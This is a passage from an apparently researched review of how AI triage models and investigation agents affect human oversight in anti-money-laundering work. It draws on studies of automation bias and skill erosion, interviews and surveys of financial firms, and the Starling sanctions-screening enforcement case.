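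Even the order of a list can affect how experts review it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which researchers shuffled the possible matches from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first, apparently because they assumed the software had ranked it highest. An analyst reviewing possible matches from a sanctions list could do the same.

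### The missing test

For a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) gave 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank four tasks each, two with a language model and two without. Half used the model on the first and third tasks and the other half on the second and fourth, so differences in task difficulty and the effects of practice should roughly cancel out. With the model, average time fell from 28.5 minutes to 13.8, and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9% (p = 0.012).

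This is encouraging for banks, but the tasks were not alert triage. They included reviewing a contract in Slovak and summarising a company from a Russian document, where a language model has an obvious advantage over someone who reads neither language well. The dissertation is also inconsistent about its design, since the abstract describes five tasks and two separate groups, only one of which used AI. It doesn't report what the staff did when the tool was wrong.

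Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* and concluded that few studies examine how anti-money-laundering professionals interact with AI or recover their trust in it after an error. The most important missing study is an experiment that gives compliance analysts some deliberately wrong scores or recommendations during their ordinary work over several months. Short experiments can't show whether analysts check less carefully after the system has been right hundreds of times in a row.

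Other fields already use this method. In *World of ScoreCraft*, people classified sleep stages with recommendations on half of the items, and the researchers deliberately made 20% of those recommendations wrong. They labelled some as coming from a person and others as coming from an AI, although the same technologist had supplied them all, which separates distrust of AI from distrust of bad advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 members of the public diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing an AI's advice. Comparing the two answers shows how often people abandon a correct answer after wrong advice, and how often the advice only confirms a mistake they had already made. A bank could ask analysts to answer before they see the model's score, but only on a small share of alerts, since asking every time would change how they work.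 It would also have to give all participants the same instructions, because *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning beforehand reduces the bias people pick up from a faulty system.

The main obstacle is the sample size needed. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong recommendations that analysts catch, an experiment would have to show each group about 385 wrong recommendations. If one alert in 100 carried a planted wrong recommendation and each analyst reviewed 2,000 alerts a year, that would take about 20 analysts in each group for a year, and more if the analysts differed widely in skill. A large bank could manage this. The planted alerts could be copies of old ones that experts had already judged, so that no real suspicious customer went unreported.

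## What happens to skill when software does the work

The fraud experiments measured decisions that analysts made with a score in front of them. They don't show whether an analyst who works with AI for years could still judge an alert alone, so the evidence has to come from other occupations. At one accounting firm, staff relied on software for seven years and then struggled to do the work without it. Studies of doctors disagree about whether AI weakens their unaided performance. In short experiments, people who lost AI help did somewhat worse than people who never had it, probably because they had missed practice.

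### An accounting firm that lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. One of the firm's units keeps accounts for other companies. When a client buys a machine, the accountants spread its cost over the years it will be in use, which is called depreciation. Tax rules and accounting practice often produce different amounts for the same machine, so the accountants have to track and reconcile both. Otherwise, the mismatch builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, and accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

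In 2008, AccComp bought software for this work. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software then calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask. It followed rules that its vendor updated when the law changed, whereas a triage model learns from data.

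As a precaution, AccComp appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. The software could display the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at it. One often stopped listening during the internal training because the software already dealt with the new rules. Another pasted the software's suggested answers into her replies to the tax office. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports they sent, but the firm never assessed how well they understood the reports.

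This did no visible harm while the software was running, because the software rarely made mistakes. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. They wanted the whole company on one system and didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old one. The accountants then had to do the calculations in Excel. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

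Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, which the old software had done automatically. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* that the accountants couldn't ask for this function in the new system because they didn't know the old one performed it. Those who planned the new system had left it out as a "luxury feature". AccComp had to call in the old software's vendor to trace the errors. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

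The accountants then had to relearn the work. They studied tax law and the old software's manual, and worked out how the software had worked from spreadsheets and from old client records, which they could still open. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant said the whole process had become clearer and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions.

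A bank that lost its AI investigation agent could have its analysts reread old case files, but they would learn less from them than accountants learn from old accounts. An accountant can recalculate an old depreciation figure and see whether her answer matches. A closed alert records only an earlier analyst's opinion, so analysts can't check their work against it in the same way.

### From reliance to lost skill

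Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case using system dynamics, a method that represents causes as loops. Fixed-asset accounting was a burden, and the firm had two ways to reduce it. The accountants could do the work attentively until practice made it easier, which took years, or hand it to the software, which helped at once.

The second solution had the side effect of making the accountants complacent, because the software kept getting things right. They paid less attention to what the task involved, stopped keeping their knowledge up to date, and accepted the software's output without much checking. As their skill declined, the task would have been harder for them to do themselves. This made the software even more attractive, and the loop continued.

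A similar loop occurred across the firm. The software saved time with no apparent downside, so managers saw no reason to enforce training, which gave the accountants even less reason to stay attentive. Neither they nor their managers would discover the loss of skill as long as the software kept working.

The same could happen to an analyst who confirms an agent's closures. If the agent always checks whether the restaurant owner made deposits at two branches on one day, the analyst may forget that this check is part of the job. She may stop reading about new laundering methods because the vendor updates the agent, and stop following the links in its summaries because they have always been correct. Her manager would see alerts cleared quickly and few complaints.

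This explanation is believable, but it rests on one firm. The researchers interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the evidence is what they remembered. The two papers also differ on how long the firm used the software, with over a decade in the earlier one and seven years in the later one. The researchers built the loops from this case, and although other accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their work, nobody has tested it on a second firm.

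The researchers found the loss of skill by accident while studying automation more generally. Their case doesn't show how common such failures are. They note that firms are reluctant to let outsiders investigate them, which could explain the lack of similar cases. But a firm that used the same software and kept its skills would have had no crisis to report.

A 2018 review by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes studies in which auditors who had long used computerised decision aids had less factual knowledge and less practical know-how. However, other research on business software found no loss of skill, or found that workers knew less about the task but more about the system. Compliance analysts might similarly become worse at investigating a restaurant but better at recognising when the triage model tends to fail, and a bank needs both abilities.

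Losing a skill also matters less if nobody needs it any more. AccComp's accounting manager valued the knowledge his team had regained, but he thought profit margins were too thin to keep doing the work by hand, and the firm later tried to automate parts of it again. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that firms must let obsolete skills go. They see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. An analyst who must approve an agent's decisions is in this position.

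### Doctors who use AI to find growths

Medicine provides some measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors became worse at finding adenomas without AI after they had begun using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 of these colonoscopies before and 648 after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

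Treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent gives the same interval. But each doctor performed many of them, and some doctors may have changed more than others, so the interval is probably too narrow.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises other researchers' published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and adjustment helps only with differences that the centres recorded. There was also no comparison group, so a seasonal change or some other trend could have caused part of the fall.

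The study also didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. If they had started to hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they could still recognise them as well as before. That would still be bad for patients, but the remedy would be to slow down rather than to retrain. If a bank's analysts started missing more suspicious alerts after it introduced an AI agent, the bank would also have to find out whether they were rushing or had lost skill.

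Critics also note that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This weakens the case that doctors lost skill, but advanced growths are less common, so a study of this size could easily miss a drop in how often doctors found them.

Doctors could come to depend on this type of AI even if it doesn't help them find more adenomas, so the earlier randomised trial that found no benefit from it doesn't rule out dependence. The AI might spot some growths that doctors would have missed, while doctors look less carefully because it is on. If these two effects cancelled out, doctors would find as many growths as before with the AI and fewer without it.

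A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

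| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI than before. In the last phase, after they had used AI, their rate looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase, so the figure mostly reflects the other four. Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

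This evidence makes a large loss of skill less likely, but it can't exclude a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial had no comparison group, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months or even a year or two of AI use weakens experienced doctors' skill.

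### Experiments that take the AI away

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing who gets AI help, then testing everyone without it. But these experiments are short and usually involve simple tasks.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 people online to solve fraction problems. One group worked on 12 problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and receive one. The other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

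The researchers probably overestimated the gap because of how they chose whom to include. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with an AI assistant could pass this test by copying its answers, so the researchers removed only 3% of that group, compared with about a quarter of the group without AI.

A second experiment corrected this. Its 667 participants first took a short test without AI. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The gap had shrunk from 17 points to 6. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but not significantly more. The second result is more trustworthy, and it suggests a small effect.

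How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. Participants also knew that wrong answers wouldn't affect their pay, which gave them little reason to keep trying.

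In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. People did some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then did more alone. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, which slightly reduced the person's bonus. The researchers analysed results from 124 people, each with at least an undergraduate degree.

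The study measured skill as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. With practice, the average rose from the first phase to the last by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The cheap-help group improved about a third less than the group without AI, but the paper reports this difference as significant only at the 10% level on a one-sided test. On the usual two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.20, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

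In the final phase, the three groups differed most clearly in speed. All were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI. A bank that tested only accuracy would miss this kind of loss. Its analysts might still reach the right answer but take too long to clear the queue if the system failed.

Wu and colleagues also examined which habits went with learning. They estimated each person's improvement, δ, with a model whose average result was roughly

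δ = 0.67 − 0.53θ + 0.13S,

where θ is the person's starting ability and S is the share of time they spent thinking before they asked for help, both measured relative to the average. People who started out weaker improved more, and so did people who thought for longer first. Once the model accounted for starting ability, the number of requests for help made almost no difference. The coefficient for S is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.246), and people who enjoy puzzles may both think longer and learn faster. But the result suggests that an analyst would learn more if she studied the restaurant owner's file before she opened the agent's summary.

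People's performance with AI was also a misleading guide to how they would perform alone. When Wu and colleagues used results from the middle phase to predict the final phase, they overestimated people who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't. Similarly, a manager who sees an analyst clear 60 alerts a day with an agent learns little about how well the analyst would do without one.

The assistant in both experiments always gave correct help, so the participants never had to catch its mistakes. A programming study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) comes closer to that part of oversight. According to Wu and colleagues, it found that AI assistance can weaken people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read code and to find and fix errors. Some ways of using AI kept people mentally engaged and preserved their learning. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples,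 so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

These experiments are mostly about learning, though they are often described as evidence of deskilling. Adults can't forget fractions in ten minutes with an assistant. The people who worked alone had solved a dozen problems and seen the correct answer whenever they were wrong, while many in the AI group had only copied answers. In the logic-puzzle experiment, even the people with cheap help improved, though they learned less than the others.

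Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) describe both problems at AccComp. One accountant had handled fixed assets before the software arrived and later lost some of her ability. A colleague had only ever handled them with the software and had never developed the manual skill. When the software was gone, neither could do the work properly. The first accountant had to recover old knowledge, while her colleague had to learn much of it for the first time.

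A bank needs different tests to detect skill loss in experienced analysts and skills that recruits never learned. If it tests an experienced analyst every year, it can see whether she is getting worse. A recruit who has always worked with an AI agent may get the same low score every year, which would look like stability. To find out what the recruit has missed, the bank needs scores from earlier recruits at the same stage, which few banks will have.

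Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, junior developers had stopped asking how to implement something or which tool to use, because AI answered those questions. They still asked senior colleagues about business rules and the design of the whole system.

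When junior analysts take their questions to the agent, senior colleagues save time but lose a way to notice what the juniors haven't understood. A new analyst who would once have asked a colleague why six deposits just below $10,000 matter can now ask the agent, and her supervisor may assume she knows the answer. The evidence is people's own impressions of their learning, however, and an agent that answers at any hour may also help someone who would have been too embarrassed to ask a colleague.

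Longer studies in education suggest that using AI can harm learning. Liu and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without help. A version that guided students removed some of the harm. Liu and colleagues also cite Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

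But AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved while they used AI but kept no significant benefit afterward. The trial had no trainees who worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether AI held the less experienced doctors back.

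Research on calculators is a further reason for caution. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, including problem-solving. People had worried about calculators for much the same reasons they now worry about AI. But a student using a calculator still has to choose which calculation to do, whereas an investigation agent selects the relevant evidence and interprets it.

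Whether AI helps or harms training may depend on what the learner does with its answer. A trainee doctor who sees a mark on the screen can still look at the tissue and judge whether it is a growth, and the laboratory can later check by examining it. A junior analyst who receives a complete summary of the restaurant owner's account has less left to do and seldom learns whether the conclusion was right.

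This matters more as banks cut junior posts, because the remaining recruits will have fewer colleagues learning the same work and may move to difficult cases sooner. If agents also prepare those cases, a bank could eventually promote people to supervise investigations before they have completed one alone.

### How far the evidence carries over to alerts

The settings differ in how much unaided practice people kept, how soon they learned about mistakes and what was at stake.

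| Setting | Unaided practice | Feedback on mistakes | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-asset accounting | Very little for seven years | Queries from clients and the tax office | Legal sanctions |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Some colonoscopies without AI | Seldom, since a missed growth stays hidden | A patient's health |
| Fraction problems | Participant's choice, for about 10 minutes | Immediate | None |
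| Logic puzzles | Participant's choice, for 20 minutes | After each puzzle | A small bonus |
| Alert review with an agent | Only cases the analyst investigates alone | Seldom | Undetected crime, fines for the bank |

The accounting case, like Bainbridge's argument, is much more relevant to investigation agents than to models that only rank alerts. The experiments weakly support the same distinction, because people learned least when they took answers from the AI instead of thinking first.

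Even an analyst who gets regular practice may lose the skills she uses least. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) suggest that automation can slowly erode a worker's skill at the more peripheral parts of a job without the worker noticing. An analyst who investigates ten cash-deposit alerts a week would probably stay competent at those, but she could forget how to recognise laundering through false trade invoices, which she might see twice a year.

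Some skills also survive disuse better than others. Margondai and colleagues describe research on pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact, but pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. For an analyst, searching a database or completing a report is probably more like flying by hand, while deciding whether the restaurant owner's explanation makes sense is closer to the skills that declined.

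Slow feedback makes the problem harder to see in a bank than at AccComp. The accountants' mistakes produced balance sheets that didn't match, and outsiders complained within months. If an analyst wrongly closes the restaurant's alert, the numbers still add up and nobody complains. A bank could withdraw its agent and notice only that work had slowed, even if its analysts were also making worse decisions.

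A bank could look for a decline in the share of alerts its analysts escalate, as the Polish study did with adenomas, but it would need much more data. A study needs about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. If analysts escalate 5% of alerts, the bank would need about 6,700 alerts in each period to detect a proportionally similar fall, from 5% to 4%. A team of 20 analysts who each review 2,000 alerts a year would need two months for each period. The bank would also have to use comparable alerts in both periods and have analysts review them without the agent, or it would face the same objections as the Polish study.

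The results on giving up apply least to compliance alerts, because people could skip a fraction problem without penalty, while an analyst can't leave an alert unanswered. But she can close it after a superficial look, and a bank that counted only completed alerts wouldn't notice. High stakes don't reliably prevent this. AccComp's accountants faced possible legal sanctions and still sent off reports they hadn't properly checked, because years of correct reports had given them no reason to worry.

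A bank depends on its staff's skill more than AccComp did in one respect. The accounting software was almost always right, so the accountants' loss of skill caused trouble only after the firm withdrew the software. A triage model or agent makes mistakes while in use, and a reviewer who samples the shelved alerts has to recognise those mistakes without help from the score. If she has lost that ability, or never had it, the bank will miss suspicious alerts even though its system is working as designed.

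## What analysts, managers and firms say about their understanding

Researchers and regulators have asked bank staff and financial firms how well they understand the AI they use. In the most detailed interviews, at a European bank, staff trusted a triage model although several knew little about how it worked. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, more firms said they partly understood the AI they used than said they fully understood it. These answers help locate gaps in knowledge, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone would notice a wrong score.

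### A triage model inside one bank

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) studied a bank while it tested a triage model. Between August 2020 and August 2021, Gerlings interviewed people who developed the model, validated it, investigated alerts or managed risk, conducting 23 interviews in all. She also sat in on meetings and observed the project from day to day. This gave her unusual access, but staff may have been less critical in front of someone so close to the project.

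The bank kept its 70 to 100 monitoring rules. For alerts from some of the simpler rules, a random forest (a model that combines the answers of many separately trained decision trees) scored how unusual the activity was, from 1 to 100. The bank tried two ways of using this score. In one, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%, and a dedicated team checked the closures. In the other, investigators saw whether the model rated an alert high, medium or low risk, then decided for themselves. Capacity planners, the senior staff who assign the alerts, used the scores to assign the riskiest ones first.

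Gerlings and Constantiou found that the explanation people needed depended on who was liable for the decision. The developers and data scientists were liable when the software closed an alert, and they could work with error statistics and technical methods such as SHAP. Investigators, who were liable when they made the decision themselves, needed to know what the score meant in terms of the customer's behaviour. Auditors might ask for reasons in either case.

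The bank deliberately hid the auto-closing version from investigators. A data scientist told Gerlings that "it doesn't really matter whether investigators understand it or not", although investigators had often said they wanted to understand it better. It could matter, because investigators sometimes had to deal with alerts that the software had closed. If the restaurant owner became part of a larger case, the case investigator might need to know why the bank had dismissed an earlier alert about him. The software left only a score, where a human investigator would have left a written comment. One investigator said the system's main risk was having to reinvestigate such alerts. A data scientist doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model closed some alerts and not others.

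The visible score created a different problem, because people could sort a queue by it without knowing how the software calculated it. One investigator never looked closely at the numbers but said that the priority label "influences me quite a bit". Another thought the score might help some people decide but might also bias their judgement. Among the capacity planners, one admitted "I don't know the meaning of the scores", and one objected strongly when told that an update might remove them. A planner who doesn't know what a low score means is unlikely to notice when low scores start to be wrong.

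Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators put little effort into alerts with low scores and more into those with high scores. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it consists of what staff said, not timed reviews or checked decisions. They suggest that the bank either hide the score from investigators or explain it better, perhaps with a method such as LIME. Hiding it seems safer, because in the later fraud experiment LIME explanations made analysts more confident without significantly improving their decisions.

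Neither investigators nor planners distrusted either version of the model. Gerlings and Constantiou think this may be because it removed false alarms without interfering with anyone's work. One investigator liked that it spread the work more evenly over the month, since the team could otherwise be overstaffed for the first 10 to 12 days and idle afterwards. Investigators also noticed that the alerts they still received were more complex, which supports the earlier guess that triage leaves analysts with a harder mix of alerts.

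This trust is less reassuring for oversight because the investigators didn't know which data the model used. One of them argued that manual review gives a broader picture of the customer than the transactions the model is "probably looking into". That may well be right, but the investigator was guessing at the model's inputs. Someone who doesn't know whether those inputs include where a customer lives can't predict which customers the model will misjudge.

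Both versions therefore left the bank with a mismatch between responsibility and knowledge. Auto-closing made data scientists answerable for decisions about customers, which are outside their expertise. When investigators could see the score, they were answerable for decisions it influenced, but the bank had not told them what it meant. The bank had partly dealt with the first problem, because its development team included transaction-monitoring specialists and investigators checked the closed alerts. Gerlings and Constantiou describe no equivalent remedy for the second.

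### What specialists and managers want

Other interviewers have mostly asked what people want from AI. Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Transaction monitoring in anti-money laundering*, spoke to eight anti-money-laundering specialists for an average of an hour each. The specialists were increasingly interested in machine learning, and their requirements for new systems included explainability, flexibility and the ability to identify new risks. These findings are useful to system designers, but wanting explanations doesn't mean a person can use them to catch errors.

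In September and October 2022, seven managers at large Ukrainian banks, two at the country's central bank and three at software companies gave interviews about AI in banking. They agreed that models that monitor transactions should be as explainable as possible, because employees have to act on the output. According to the managers, staff who monitor transactions usually welcomed AI as long as they understood how it worked and how well it performed. The banks generally used simple models for this work and left the decision on each suspicious transaction to a person. They also regarded bought systems as black boxes and preferred software that their own IT staff had built and could change quickly when the law changed.

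Yet the same managers rated acceptance by internal users among the least important considerations for an AI system. This seems inconsistent with their emphasis on explaining the system to employees, unless they saw explanation mainly as a regulatory requirement. No analysts took part, so the claim that staff understood and welcomed the software comes only from their managers.

*Perspectives on explainable AI in the financial sector*, an interview study by the Dutch central bank (DNB), found that the aspects of explainability that mattered depended on what the AI was used for. Gerlings and Constantiou similarly found that data scientists and investigators within a single bank needed different explanations of the same score.

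The European and Ukrainian interviews took place before banks had investigation agents. An agent would remove one of the complaints Gerlings heard, since it writes a reason for every closure in language an investigator can follow. But the investigator would then have to judge whether that was the real reason, and in the tests by Torres and colleagues it sometimes wasn't.

### Surveys of British firms

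The Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 18 international banks. Of the roughly 100 firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they had a complete understanding.

The main reason for partial understanding was that firms had not built the models themselves. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, but 64% of those in risk and compliance. British compliance teams are therefore more likely than most departments to work with a model built outside their firm. They could well understand their models less than firms do overall, although the published answers are for whole firms, not their compliance departments.

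Among firms that already used AI, 81% used at least one explanation method, most often a ranking of features or SHAP, but only 34% claimed complete understanding.

Most firms using or planning to use AI also held at least three people or bodies accountable for its uses and results. Executives were named by 72% of firms, developers and data scientists by 64%, and the business users by 57%. If Gerlings and Constantiou are right that liability determines what explanation a person needs, many of these firms need several explanations of each model.

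The Bank of England and the FCA repeated the survey in 2026. Summaries of the main results in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) show how much the technology had changed in two years.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 gave full responses |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
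| Supplied by third parties | 33% of AI uses | 39% of AI systems |
| Foundation models or generative AI | 17% of AI uses (foundation models) | 56% of AI systems (generative AI) |
| High autonomy | 2% of AI uses made fully autonomous decisions | 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy |

Legal 500 warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Participation in 2026 was also voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. The ten respondents with the most AI ran 43% of all the systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. Figures for the share of systems are therefore weighted heavily towards these ten firms.

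Third parties supplied 53% of the highly material systems in 2026, which Lewis Silkin calls a significant increase. In 2024, firms gave third-party supply as the reason they only partially understood their AI, and that reason now applies to more of the AI they consider important. About 80% of the firms that gave full responses had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Those people need to judge an agent's advice, but the 2024 answers predate most of these agents.

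The FCA's findings also give reason to be cautious about what firms report. In 2024, 84% of firms using AI said they had someone accountable for their AI framework. But according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found in October 2026 that some firms had deployed AI before setting up clear governance, leaving no clear way to escalate risks or challenge decisions when risks emerged. A firm can therefore have an accountable executive but no clear way for an analyst to challenge a score she thinks is wrong.

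### Hong Kong and a vendor-linked survey

Hong Kong's figures are more about adoption than understanding. The HKMA asked banks with significant operations there to study whether they could use AI to monitor suspicious activity, and to draw up plans. It then charted the uses they expected to have in risk detection, alert triage and investigation by 2025, 2026 and 2027. The chart's scale stops at 50%, so apparently no more than half of the banks expect to use AI for triage by 2027. The HKMA also says that more than half of financial institutions report using AI in risk functions, but fewer than a third have fully integrated model governance across the teams that run and check the models.

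Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025) covers compliance more directly, through an online survey of compliance, risk and technology staff at 125 banks and similar institutions. The cover links to Hawk, a company that sells AI for detecting financial crime, so the report's findings deserve some caution, especially those about savings and plans to buy more.

Sixty percent of respondents ranked a lack of in-house expertise or resources to oversee and support AI as their main business obstacle. This finding is awkward for a vendor because it suggests that customers can't supervise the product, but it is also convenient because vendors sell support.

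As their organisations became more used to AI, 59% of respondents worried less about how well the models performed. Only 13% worried less about interpreting or trusting the models' output, while 33% worried more. Banks seem to have become more comfortable with their models without finding them much easier to understand. If these answers are accurate, a few more years of use alone won't close that gap.

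Twenty-eight percent of respondents said that their employer encouraged AI but that they didn't use it at work, so their answers may describe a colleague's difficulties or the bank's official view. Someone who reviews alerts with a model every day could give a quite different account.

### Why stated understanding says little about oversight

A firm that claims complete understanding may still be unable to oversee its system. The Bank of England and the FCA asked about AI technologies, so a firm could truthfully claim complete understanding because its data scientists know how gradient boosting works. That doesn't show whether an analyst could recognise a false story from the restaurant owner. In 2024 the median number of AI uses was 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks, so one answer had to cover uses as different as chatbots and fraud detection. Firms also had some reason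 to sound competent, because their regulators were asking.

Individuals can overrate themselves without any such motive. The accountants at AccComp did not notice how much they depended on their software until the firm withdrew it. Analysts who seldom learn the outcome of their decisions have even less evidence to check their confidence against.

But the answers can also make oversight look worse than it is. An analyst who only partly understands the model can still see that a customer's invoices are forged and reopen the alert. Her limited technical knowledge matters more when she has to work out which other customers are affected by the same fault in the model.

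Admitting partial understanding may be a sign of expertise. The data scientist who doubted that anyone could fully explain the model's closures probably knew more about it than most of the bank's staff. A firm that has tested its model and found weaknesses has good reason to answer "partial", while a firm that has never looked for any may answer "complete". Firms with simple systems can also claim complete understanding more easily than firms with complicated ones, even if the simple systems miss more crime. The 46% and 34% therefore can't be read as the shares of firms with poor and good oversight, respectively.

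Surveyors could learn more by asking questions that have correct answers. They could ask an analyst which rules generate the alerts that the model scores, whether the model receives the customer's address, and what happens after she rejects its recommendation, then compare her answers with the system's documentation and records. This would test what she knows about the model and how to challenge it, but someone would still have to give her a case to find out whether she can recognise a suspicious customer.

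## Enforcement cases in which firms failed to oversee their monitoring systems

When a regulator penalises a firm over its monitoring, it often publishes what the system missed, which tests the firm ran and who raised concerns. These records are better evidence of oversight than a firm's survey answers, because investigators can read the firm's internal messages and reports. At Starling, TD Bank and Coinbase, fairly simple checks would have exposed the main problems, and each firm was warned long before it fixed them. The orders give no example of analysts who lost a skill by relying on software, though the investigators weren't looking for one.

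### Starling's missing sanctions alerts

Starling's policy was to screen its customers against British, European, UN and American sanctions lists, but its software compared individual customers only with listed people who were British citizens or residents. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), that was 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, or about 1%. The fault lasted from July 2017 until early 2023, by which time the bank had grown from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million.

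Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, Starling Bank's screening system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers. The bank kept no figures on its sanctions alerts, so nobody noticed. After fixing the software, it rescreened 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts. Most were probably false, but the bank found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

An employee could have discovered the fault in minutes by entering a listed person as a test customer, because there was a 99% chance that the system would raise no alert for a name picked at random from the list. Starling had no formal method for such tests and no record that anyone had ever run one. When its compliance and risk staff finally reviewed the screening in January 2023, they found the fault that month.

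Somebody at Starling did know that the screening was narrow. In March 2021 the FCA had told the bank that it was screening only against people with known links to the UK, which contradicted Starling's own policy. The bank had accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to Britain without the authorities knowing, but gave little justification. It apparently didn't know how few names the screening covered, or that the alerts had stopped. Also in 2021, a consultancy found that compliance staff weren't checking the screening controls often enough.

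Starling's own review identified a "capability gap" among the people who governed sanctions screening. They did not understand well enough how to use the UK list, and the bank's procedure for handling alerts didn't explain what a sanctions alert was. Starling had grown very fast and had probably never built up the knowledge it needed. The notice contains no evidence that these people had once understood sanctions and then forgotten.

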